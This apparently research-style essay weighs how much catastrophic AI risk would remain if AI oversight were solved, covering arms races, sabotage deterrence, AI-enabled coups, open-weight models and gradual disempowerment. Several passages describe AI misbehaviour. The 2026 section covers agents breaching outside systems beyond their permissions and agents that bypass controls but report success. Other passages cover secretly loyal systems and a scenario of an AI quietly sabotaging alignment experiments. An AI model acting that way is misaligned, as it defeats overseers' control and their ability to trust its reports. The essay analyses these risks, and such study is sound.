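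Doubt also deters leaders. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Solved oversight would remove some of this doubt, since the president would know that the system wasn't lying or making careless mistakes. But even a perfect overseer has to rely on the available evidence, and a hidden submarine may leave none. If the chance of success were 60%, the overseer would report it as 60%, which should put most leaders off.

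AI could also help the side that is hiding its missiles. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may preserve deterrence by improving military deception, acting as a "fog of war machine". Hendrycks and colleagues list the same use of AI among the things that could undermine deterrence. Both could be right, because deception protects hidden missiles but also makes it harder for a government to tell whether an attack has begun.

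*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues, by contrast, that disarming a nuclear power is physically possible but has always cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building missiles wins. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival has no comparable AI, the country building interceptors wins. A country with a large AI lead could then afford thousands of interceptors in space, and the satellites and underwater drones to track submarines. Pimpale expects that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

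A tenfold cut looks optimistic on his own figures. He uses the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% to 22%. Even if AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. The remaining money is spent on building and launching the rockets, which includes some office work but also welding, assembly and materials.

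Pimpale argues that parts would get cheaper too. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Savings on parts could make up much of the difference, but only if AI also cuts costs throughout the supply chain. Even a tenfold cut would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut.

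His argument also requires the rival to remain far behind. If the rival gets similar AI a year later, its missiles and decoys become cheaper too. So deterrence will probably survive if AI improves gradually enough for rivals to notice and respond. Its survival is much less certain if AI improves suddenly, and Lalwani acknowledged that a very fast takeoff could change her conclusion. In either case, subnuclear dominance is more likely than a strategic monopoly because it doesn't require finding every submarine.

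### War over a lead that doesn't exist yet

A country may start a war because it expects a rival to gain a decisive lead, even if the rival would never have gained one. Suppose a government thinks losing its independence would be five times as bad as a limited war, and that a limited attack would reliably stop the rival's AI project. Attacking then seems worthwhile if the government thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of ending its independence, though the true chance might be 1%.

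The rival could promise not to abuse its lead, but nobody could enforce the promise once the rival had a strategic monopoly, so a frightened government would have little reason to believe it.

People have proposed such attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. The Soviet Union later broke up without going to war against its rivals, so even a superpower in decline doesn't always fight to stop its decline.

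AI might leave governments less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast, in which case the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within a day, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

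Preparations for an attack can be dangerous too. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrent to build more weapons, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing before the first enemy warhead lands. A false alarm like the one Petrov dealt with in 1983 would then be more likely to start a war.

Giving each side a perfect overseer might not prevent a war, because each overseer would judge what is best for its own country. The leading country's overseer should consider the risk of an attack before it approves the AI project, and it might reject the project for that reason. But if it correctly decides the risk is worth taking, the rival's overseer could also be correct to advise its government to attack.

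### Whether racing makes sense

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating if the assumptions of people who want the United States to race are true. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first country that built it, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

A rival that sees a US superintelligence project coming has good reason to attack it. It might instead steal the research and keep up, which would erase the lead. The United States could avoid an attack if the rival didn't realise how important superintelligence was, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the buildings, electricity and people involved would make that very difficult. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that either country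 would risk losing it by slowing down for safety.

Even if nobody attacks, the winner might lose control of its system. A decisive advantage would require extremely rapid progress, because rivals could match or interrupt anything slower, and such rapid progress leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. If the winner keeps control of the system, the few people in charge of it gain the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so a country that raced to protect democracy might lose its own.

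Solved oversight would remove most of the danger of losing control, which is one of the main reasons not to race. In one of the paper's examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. With a perfect overseer, the 10% risk would fall to almost nothing, and the United States might go ahead even if it thought China had only a 1% chance of building superintelligence, unless the danger of war or a coup stopped it.

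The hopeful case in the paper is that countries are in a trust dilemma, where neither wants to race unless it expects the other to. In the paper's example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks the chance of the other holding back is more than one in nine. This is why, according to the paper, checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

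The one-in-nine figure depends heavily on the assumption that racing alone is worth only 2 to a country. If it were worth 9, each country would need to be at least 50% confident that the other wouldn't race. If it were worth 12, both would race even if they trusted each other completely.

According to the paper, a superintelligence project would probably be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make compliance with an agreement easier to check. That seems doubtful, because companies that say they are trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and a data centre that trains one kind of system can train the other. The paper itself notes that checking would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

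### RAND's model of a race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when a country is better off racing, without assuming the answer. In their RAND model, two countries simultaneously each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI.

The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is below 50%. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

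A country that accelerates while the other doesn't raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, but accelerating also subtracts c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain before subtracting c is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows one country's expected payoff for a low and a high value of c.

| Own pace | Other country's pace | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
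|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 at the baseline pace. When c is 30, neither wants to accelerate if the other holds back, so an agreement can last. But each will still accelerate if it expects the other to, because it will suffer the shared loss anyway.

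Now suppose c is 30, and 20 of that comes from the risk of losing control of the AI system. Solving oversight would lower c to 10. If the countries were already racing, their payoffs would rise from 30 to 50. But if they had been holding back, each would now have a reason to break the agreement, and their payoffs would fall from 60 to 50. Making AI safer for its owners could therefore start a race that the countries had avoided out of fear. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever solving oversight brings c below the gain from accelerating.

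Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI may take many rounds to arrive and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each country can keep the other at the baseline pace by threatening to accelerate forever if the other does. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this works as long as the countries earn more when both are careful than when both race. It becomes harder as AGI gets closer, and it works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

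The model assumes that both countries have the same information and payoffs, and that the cost is no higher when both accelerate than when one does. It also treats war as part of the cost c, so neither country can choose to attack the other's project. *The Manhattan Trap* describes such an attack as one of the main dangers of racing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the possibility of an attack could keep the peace. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

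A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Defending against this would be very hard. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Burying it also wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Knowing this, countries might not start AI projects that rivals would attack, which would delay superintelligence without a treaty.

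Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this to remain stable without further measures. They want governments to make clear which actions would lead to which responses, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a larger war. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. AI systems could carry out the inspections and report only whether a project broke the rules, without revealing its secrets.

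Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the threat works only while countries can see and interfere with each other's projects. Security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI system but weak enough for a rival government to get in. That may be possible while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but may not stay possible. They rate the danger of war under this arrangement as high and the danger of losing control of AI as medium.

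It's also unclear when a country should carry out its threat. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, but AI systems improve a little at a time, and each improvement may seem too small to justify bombing a data centre. Pimpale warns that sabotage works only if it comes early, because once the lead is large, the dangerous systems already exist. But an early attack is more likely to hit a project that would never have been dangerous.

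Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training often goes wrong on its own, which helps hide sabotage. But a government that thinks it has had bad luck won't be deterred. If it later discovers the sabotage, it may suspect more whenever something fails and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

The threat of sabotage might discourage an obvious attempt to gain a strategic monopoly, but it's a risky way to manage ordinary competition. Solving oversight would do little to change that, because rivals would worry less about an accident but just as much about what a country might do with a system that obeyed it perfectly.

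### Coups without accomplices

A small group could also use obedient AI systems to seize power in its own country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a rarely noticed protection, the need for many helpers. Even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government.

The people whose help is needed to seize power can refuse. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and announced a new German government. Civil servants wouldn't carry out its orders, workers went on strike, and the government collapsed within days. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed after three days.

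Suppose each person in a plot has a 1% chance of refusing or warning someone. With 1,000 people, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%.

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup easier:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might obey the head of an institution whatever the law says.
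- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helps to build a system could make it secretly loyal to them, so that it seems to serve the army until they need it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people might be the only ones able to use an AI system that is better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

Forethought, which published the report, says the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three forms a coup could take. Plotters might turn existing armed forces against the government, or a private group might build an AI-controlled army. An elected leader might also use AI to dismantle the courts and other limits on their power without any single dramatic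 event.

Solved oversight would help against AI systems with secret loyalties. If an army's AI system proposed to help a plotter, the army's overseer would recognise the plan and block it, unless the plotter controlled the overseer. Oversight wouldn't help against a president who openly ordered AI soldiers to arrest the opposition if the overseer worked for the president.

Solving oversight might even make this kind of coup more attractive. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting one would have to trust the AI systems to seize power and then hand it over, since few humans would be left to control them. The plotters might well lose everything to their own AI systems. Perfect oversight would remove that risk.

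### Who would enforce the safeguards

Davidson and colleagues divide the proposed safeguards between AI companies and governments. The table lists each safeguard, the people best placed to enforce it, and its most obvious weakness.

| Safeguard | Who could enforce it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against misusing AI | AI companies | Their leaders may be the plotters |
| Audits for secret loyalties | AI companies, ideally with outside auditors | Auditors need deep access and may still miss a well-hidden loyalty |
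| Sharing the most advanced systems with several groups | AI companies, or a regulator that requires it | More people could misuse the systems |
| Principles for how governments use AI | Legislatures and courts | They depend on officials to obey |
| Closer government supervision of AI companies | Regulators | It may give a head of state more control over the companies |
| Buying critical AI systems from several independent suppliers | Ministries and armed forces | The suppliers may all rely on the same underlying model |

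Many of these safeguards depend on the people they are supposed to restrain, and would be more reliable if several institutions had to agree. In the air programme, for example, an update that changed who controls the devices could require approval from the company, a court and the health ministries of several countries, each with its own overseer. A plotter would then have to win over all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a similar approach on a larger scale, spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

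Another idea is to build the refusal into the AI systems. *The Manhattan Trap* compares this to wanting soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and says a superintelligence would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. This would restore some of the protection that human helpers provide today. But someone has to write the principles, check that nobody has removed them, and decide what happens when the system's interpretation of the law conflicts with an elected government's.

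### The September 2026 accord and dialogue

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

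An external auditor could help against secret loyalties if the company let the auditor examine how its AI systems were trained, and if the auditor could tell someone outside the company what it found. But a company that ignored the accord would face only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The reported commitments also don't restrict what the president can do with AI, although heads of state are among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

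Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. An official who answers to the president may be able to pressure the companies but is poorly placed to restrain the president.

After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In its statement the next day, China used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

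The incident channel could prevent some wars. If a Chinese data centre failed and Beijing suspected sabotage, the two governments could discuss it before either retaliated. But the reported terms don't limit what either country may build, and they don't provide for inspections. In RAND's model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. Talking gives it little reason to change that expectation unless it can verify what its rival says. The day after the American announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

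## Systems outside oversight and harm from many small actions

The companies that signed the White House accord don't control all the world's powerful AI systems, so some systems will run without an overseer. Even when systems are overseen, thousands of correctly approved actions could add up to a result that nobody would have approved.

### How systems come to run without an overseer

A rival developer might not use the overseer, because it does not know how to build one or does not want the expense and delay. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its figures for spring 2026, models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all scored between about 155 and 159. If three of these companies had used a perfect overseer, the fourth could still have run a system about as capable without one.

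People who download an open-weight model can also run it without its developer's checks. The developer has published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and can't recall the copies. Anyone who steals the weights of an unpublished model can also run it without the checks.

A system can also go beyond what its developer authorised. Suppose a company lets an AI agent read public web pages to answer questions about hospital ventilation, and the same connection also happens to give it access to a hospital's computers. An overseer would forbid the agent from entering them, but only if the company's software pauses that action and sends it to the overseer for approval.

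### How long a leaders-only safeguard lasts

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see beforehand, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers sometimes run open models through outside companies whose versions work less well. The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate of six to seven months for cyber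 capabilities.

So if only the leading companies use a safeguard, it delays each new danger by four to eight months. Suppose that in January a leading model becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and a perfect overseer blocks every such request. Somebody who wants that help will probably be able to download a model that gives it by some point between May and September. The overseer will then make little difference to that person, even though it still blocks every request to the leading model.

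The delay is valuable if people use it to prepare. Four months is an average over many skills, so the delay may be shorter for a particular danger if open models catch up sooner in the relevant skill. If a model is stolen, there is no delay.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents belonging to two leading developers repeatedly got into outside systems that they had no permission to enter:

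- In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in.
- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.
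- In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access to somebody else's systems, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.
- The same month, it emerged that an OpenAI agent doing research had hacked an Australian national healthcare database, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*.

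In *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026), Carlson describes the Australian target as Medicare's statistics reporting service, which sounds less alarming than a national healthcare database. He adds that agents accessed a research organisation's non-public data and altered a third party's database. These accounts describe harm to data and computers but none to people.

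These incidents are strong evidence that coverage is a problem. An overseer wouldn't have needed special insight to see that an agent shouldn't break into another company. But ITPro found that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases, so a better overseer would have helped only if the developers had also made the agents wait for its decision. The incidents happened during training or evaluation, when the developer chooses what the agent can access.

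Businesses that use agents may know even less about what those agents are doing. One security executive told ITPro that an agent may delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went fine. The article also says OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches involving their agents. This is weak evidence because the claim is tentative and leaves open how many of the breaches were serious.

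The incidents are weaker evidence about catastrophe. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers nine days after the Hugging Face attack began and moved to contain them, so people could still correct the error. With a more capable system, people might have less than nine days to do so.

Developers can do a lot to control their own agents by cutting off outside connections or requiring approval for each one, but these measures don't affect copies of an open model that other people run.

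### Defence by systems that have an overseer

Well-overseen AI systems might protect people from systems outside oversight by using up those systems' opportunities to do harm, as Christiano hopes aligned systems will do. The leading companies have better models than most people who download one, and can run far more copies. They could also use their lead of a few months to prepare.

Whether this works depends on how quickly each side can act. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two power-seeking AI systems. The one that develops first needs time AT to prepare an attack. The other starts later by a lag LT and needs time DT to prepare its defence. The attack succeeds if it comes before the defence is ready:

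AT < LT + DT.

In one example, the attack takes 30 units of time on average, the lag is 15 and the defence takes 3. Even allowing for uncertainty about all three, the attack has about a 0.3% chance of finishing first. In another example, the lag is 60 and the attack takes 6, so the attacker almost always wins.

Here the attacker has the head start. If the overseen systems have it instead, LT is negative. If they lead by four months, a defence is ready in time if it takes less than four months plus the time the attacker needs. Suppose the attacker needs one month, which gives the defenders five. They could fix a program and distribute the new version in time, since that takes three months, but vaccinating the world would take more than twelve. The air programme takes ten years, so it would have to start more than nine years before the leaders had a model this dangerous.

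Defenders probably have their best chance in software, if they put enough work into it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but that defenders may gain it when investment is high. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker finds five of them at random. If the defenders have fixed 50, there is about a 3% chance that all five are already fixed. If they've fixed 95, the chance is about 77%. The program is safe only when all 100 are fixed. Overseen systems might be able to fix them all, because they can keep searching long after human engineers would give up.

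Someone still has to install the fixes. A system with a good overseer won't break into a hospital's computers to repair them, so it has to wait for permission, which an attacker doesn't need.

Defense is harder in biology because one release may be enough to start a pandemic, while protection has to reach billions of people and requires factories, trials and time. DNA screening and cleaner air would help, but neither depends mainly on having a smarter model.

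Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with many superintelligent systems than with one. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single dominant system probably won't share them, but about a tenth of a large population will, and those systems can advocate for people. They acknowledge that people could become casualties if the systems kept fighting each other.

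That argument works much better where defence has the advantage. Suppose 990 of 1,000 powerful systems have a perfect overseer, and each of the other ten has a 5% chance per year of causing a disaster unless it is stopped. If nobody can stop them, the chance of at least one disaster within a year is about 40%. If the 990 overseen systems can block nine out of ten attempts, the chance falls to about 5%.

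### A world that gets worse in small pieces

Even if every system had an overseer, harm could still build up slowly. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change to its infrastructure or government has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and no single decision matters much. He thinks AI could still cause enormous trouble there if nobody understood what it was doing at each step, because the situation could get worse a little at a time.

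Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes one way this could happen. AI systems may become much better at achieving what people can measure than what people want. For example, a police force that rewards a system for lowering reported crime may get fewer reports rather than fewer crimes.

Solved oversight would prevent the harm in this example, since a correct verdict on the police plan would account for the unreported crimes. Overseers would also reject many of Christiano's small pieces once they understood them. The harder case is when people understand every piece and each is acceptable by itself.

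### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system trying to take it, since the economy, culture and the state serve people's interests partly because they depend on people.

In the economy, AI systems replace workers and then managers, so people lose their wages and their say in what companies do. Groups whose beliefs ruined them tended to disappear, so culture has always had to keep people alive and productive. If machines do the work, a belief that harms people can spread without making its followers poorer. AI systems would also produce more and more of what people read and watch.

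States need citizens to pay taxes and serve in armies. A state that gets most of its money from taxing AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

These changes can reinforce each other. For example, a government that no longer needs its citizens could use AI to influence what they believe, which would make it harder for them to organise against the government. The paper concludes that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

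*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that a gradual loss of control doesn't come from one agent or lead to one defining event. This leaves an overseer with no obvious action to block. The paper therefore expects much of the protection to come later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

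### Who would lose power

Critics doubt that everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages, but notes that somebody will own the AI systems and collect the profits. Governments could tax those profits, and people with money would still decide which films and news succeed. On this view, a few people would probably end up with nearly all the power. Its rough guess is that, if developers solve alignment, all humans losing power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

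One defender of the hypothesis answered by imagining a contest between two teams of people and AI systems. Each week, one team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender expects that the first team would win and that its people would then no longer be in charge either.

Another compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on workers. The first employs one person at $5,000 and five AI workers at $1,000 each, while the second employs ten AI workers. The second company gets more done and drives the first out of business. This is a good argument that the employee will lose their job, but it doesn't show that the second company's owner will lose the company, because an AI system could compete just as hard for an owner who did no work.

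Solving oversight would strengthen the critics' case, because owners and presidents could get reliable warnings that a plan would make them lose power. Duvenaud himself accepts that AI agents aligned to a person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for them. But the warnings would help only if people wanted them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible future in which most people prefer AI systems that flatter them, stop caring about what happens in twenty years, and ignore the minority who object. Such warnings and help would also be little comfort to the majority who lost their influence early on.

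A different objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička argues that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes things worse. Workers strike, voters change governments, and movements form in response to what people expect, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives.

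He's right that a smooth decline without opposition is unlikely. But opposition works only while people still have something to withhold, and an upheaval could itself be a disaster.

### Six thousand correct approvals

Suppose people do 80% of a country's essential work, such as running its power stations, railways and food supply. If the government tries to abolish elections, they can stop it with a general strike, as German workers stopped the coup of 1920. Assume a strike works as long as people do at least 30% of the work.

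Six thousand employers each propose to move 0.01% of the country's essential work from people to AI systems. Each handover would save $1 million a year. The employers treat their workers well and offer them generous pensions.

An overseer reviews each employer's proposal separately and considers everybody's interests, including the value of being able to strike. For each proposal, it correctly predicts that the other 5,999 employers will go ahead, which will leave people doing 20.01% of the work. Approving the proposal would lower that share to 20%. A strike would fail at either level, so rejecting the proposal would waste $1 million and protect nobody.

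The same reasoning applies to all 6,000 proposals. Every verdict is right, and together they save $6 billion a year, but they also remove people's ability to strike, which was the country's last defence against a dictator. If the overseers had rejected 1,000 of the proposals, people would have kept 30% of the work and could still strike.

The result doesn't depend on ignorance, selfishness, or secret cooperation between AI systems. The result would be different if the employers applied one at a time and nobody knew who would apply next. The overseer might then stop at the 5,000th handover, because the next would take people below 30%. Most real cases probably fall in between, with many employers deciding at about the same time and no threshold that everyone can see.

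### Judging whole policies

An overseer could avoid the mistake by judging the policy the employers are following together. If someone asked whether all employers should hand over essential work whenever it saves money, the correct answer would be that they should stop after 5,000 handovers.

But each employer has proposed only its own handover, and nobody has proposed that policy. Some public body would therefore have to add up the proposals and work out their combined effect. It could do this every month, as statistical offices already do for employment and prices. With accurate reports, the overseer could warn the country well before it lost the ability to strike.

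Somebody then has to enforce the limit. Many governments face a similar problem with fishing. One boat's catch makes almost no difference to the number of fish in the sea, so governments limit the total catch and divide it among the boats. The country could likewise issue 5,000 permits for handovers. Ordinary oversight of single actions would then be useful again, because the overseer could reject any handover without a permit.

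Fishing quotas work poorly when boats from other countries ignore them, and permits for AI would have the same weakness. A country that kept more people in essential jobs would have higher costs than one that didn't. If the two were military rivals, the first country's government might decide that the permits put it at too great a disadvantage, and an overseer judging what was best for that country could correctly agree.

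People would also disagree about where to set the limit. The 30% figure is invented, and nobody knows how much work people need to do to keep their influence over a government. Some would happily give up influence for shorter working hours. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. An overseer can predict the effects of each limit, but those predictions don't determine what people ought to want.

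It is also unclear who should control an overseer with the authority to block any national policy. Whoever controlled it would hold much of the power that the limit was meant to preserve. It would be safer for the overseer to publish its forecasts and leave the decision to voters and legislatures, although they might ignore the forecasts.

Corrigibility, meaning that AI systems let people correct them, would certainly help, but it wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, as a commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* thinks it would. Even if all 6,000 systems in the example let people stop them, the country still couldn't stop them if nobody else knew how to run the power stations. The country would also need to pay for a reserve of trained people who could take over the work, including in years when they had nothing to do.

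## How much of the risk would remain

If oversight were solved, people would still face the risk of coups, AI systems that nobody oversees, and a slow loss of influence. It is hard to say how much of the total risk these make up, partly because "most of the risk comes from failures of oversight" can mean either that most catastrophes would begin with such a failure or that most of the risk would disappear if the failures stopped.

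### Two meanings of "most"

Imagine 1,000 possible futures. In 600 of them, oversight fails at an early stage and people lose control, for example because an AI system takes over the computers it runs on. Another 250 of the remaining 400 (62.5%) end in catastrophe later for some other reason. That makes 850 catastrophes, of which about 71% come from the early failure of oversight. These numbers, and all the numbers about futures below, are invented.

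If oversight never fails, the 600 futures reach the later stage. If 62.5% of them fail there too, 375 still end in catastrophe, so solving oversight saves only 225. The total risk falls from 85% to 62.5%, a relative drop of about 26%.

Preventing only the later catastrophes would save 250 futures, slightly more than preventing only the early ones, even though later catastrophes are just 29% of the total. This is because a future saved from an early catastrophe could still be lost in the later stage, while no further stage follows for those 250.

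The result is very different if the later stage is fairly safe:

| Fail early | Fail later, of those that remain | Total risk | Share of catastrophes that are early | Risk without early failures | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.5% | 85% | 71% | 62.5% | 26% |
| 60% | 10% | 64% | 94% | 10% | 84% |
| 95% | 80% | 99% | 96% | 80% | 19% |

Early failures cause about 95% of the catastrophes in both of the last two rows, but preventing them cuts the risk by 84% in one and 19% in the other. When nearly every future fails early, few reach the later stage, so later catastrophes are rare even if that stage is very dangerous.

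If e is the chance of failing early and l is the chance that a surviving future fails later, the total risk is e + (1 − e)l. Preventing early failures would reduce it to l, a fall of e(1 − l). As a proportion of the total risk, this fall is the share of catastrophes that are early, multiplied by 1 − l. The two meanings of "most" therefore agree only when the later risk is small.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same structure in its model of AI and economic growth. AI that greatly speeds up growth arrives with probability p₁, takes over with probability p₂ and is misaligned with probability p₃. If it is aligned, doom still has probability p₄. The total probability of doom is p₁p₂[p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄], so perfect alignment would still leave a risk of p₁p₂p₄. If p₃ is 60% and p₄ is 62.5%, perfect alignment again cuts the risk by 26%, whatever p₁ and p₂ are.

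### Where Habryka, Shlegeris and Hubinger stand

Habryka expects most futures to end in catastrophe by the time an AI system seizes control, and most of the rest to end in catastrophe later. He gave no figures, but if "most" means more than half in both cases, the total risk is above 75%, and preventing every early failure would still leave it above 50%.

Solved oversight might not prevent every early failure. Habryka thinks the most likely one is that a reckless team puts an AI system in charge of its own training, and in that case nobody would ask an overseer. If this accounts for 200 of the 600 early failures, then with oversight solved, 800 futures would reach the later stage and 500 of those would fail. The total risk would be 70%, only 18% lower than before in relative terms.

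His pessimism about the later stage doesn't fully apply here, though, because an overseer who could judge the plans of much smarter systems would make that stage safer.

Shlegeris's claim that little of the risk lies in pivotal acts is compatible with every row of the table, since it leaves open how likely a coup or a war would be. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Suppose solved oversight would prevent all of those takeovers. The total risk would fall by 35 percentage points if nothing else went wrong in those futures, but by only about 13 if 62.5% of them went wrong in some other way.

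The early and late stages can also be parts of one catastrophe. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic but gave only his own views in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024). He thinks most of the direct risk of a takeover comes from systems more intelligent than people. But he thinks people looking back would probably find that things had gone wrong earlier, with systems of roughly human ability. He expects the critical point to come at about the time AI systems take over most alignment research.

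In one of his scenarios, a fictional company has an AI system run the experiments meant to reveal whether the system itself is misaligned. Employees approve each action in advance. The system spoils the experiments in ways that look like ordinary mistakes, so the company never removes its misaligned goal. If a far more capable successor with the same goal later takes over, the takeover results from this earlier sabotage.

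A perfect overseer would have rejected the sabotage and so prevented the later takeover. If half of the later catastrophes begin this way, solving oversight removes the early failures and also cuts the later risk from 62.5% to about 31%. The total risk then falls from 85% to about 31%, a 63% reduction, compared with 26% from removing the early failures alone. If the later risk was only 10%, halving it matters much less, raising the reduction in total risk from 84% to 92%.

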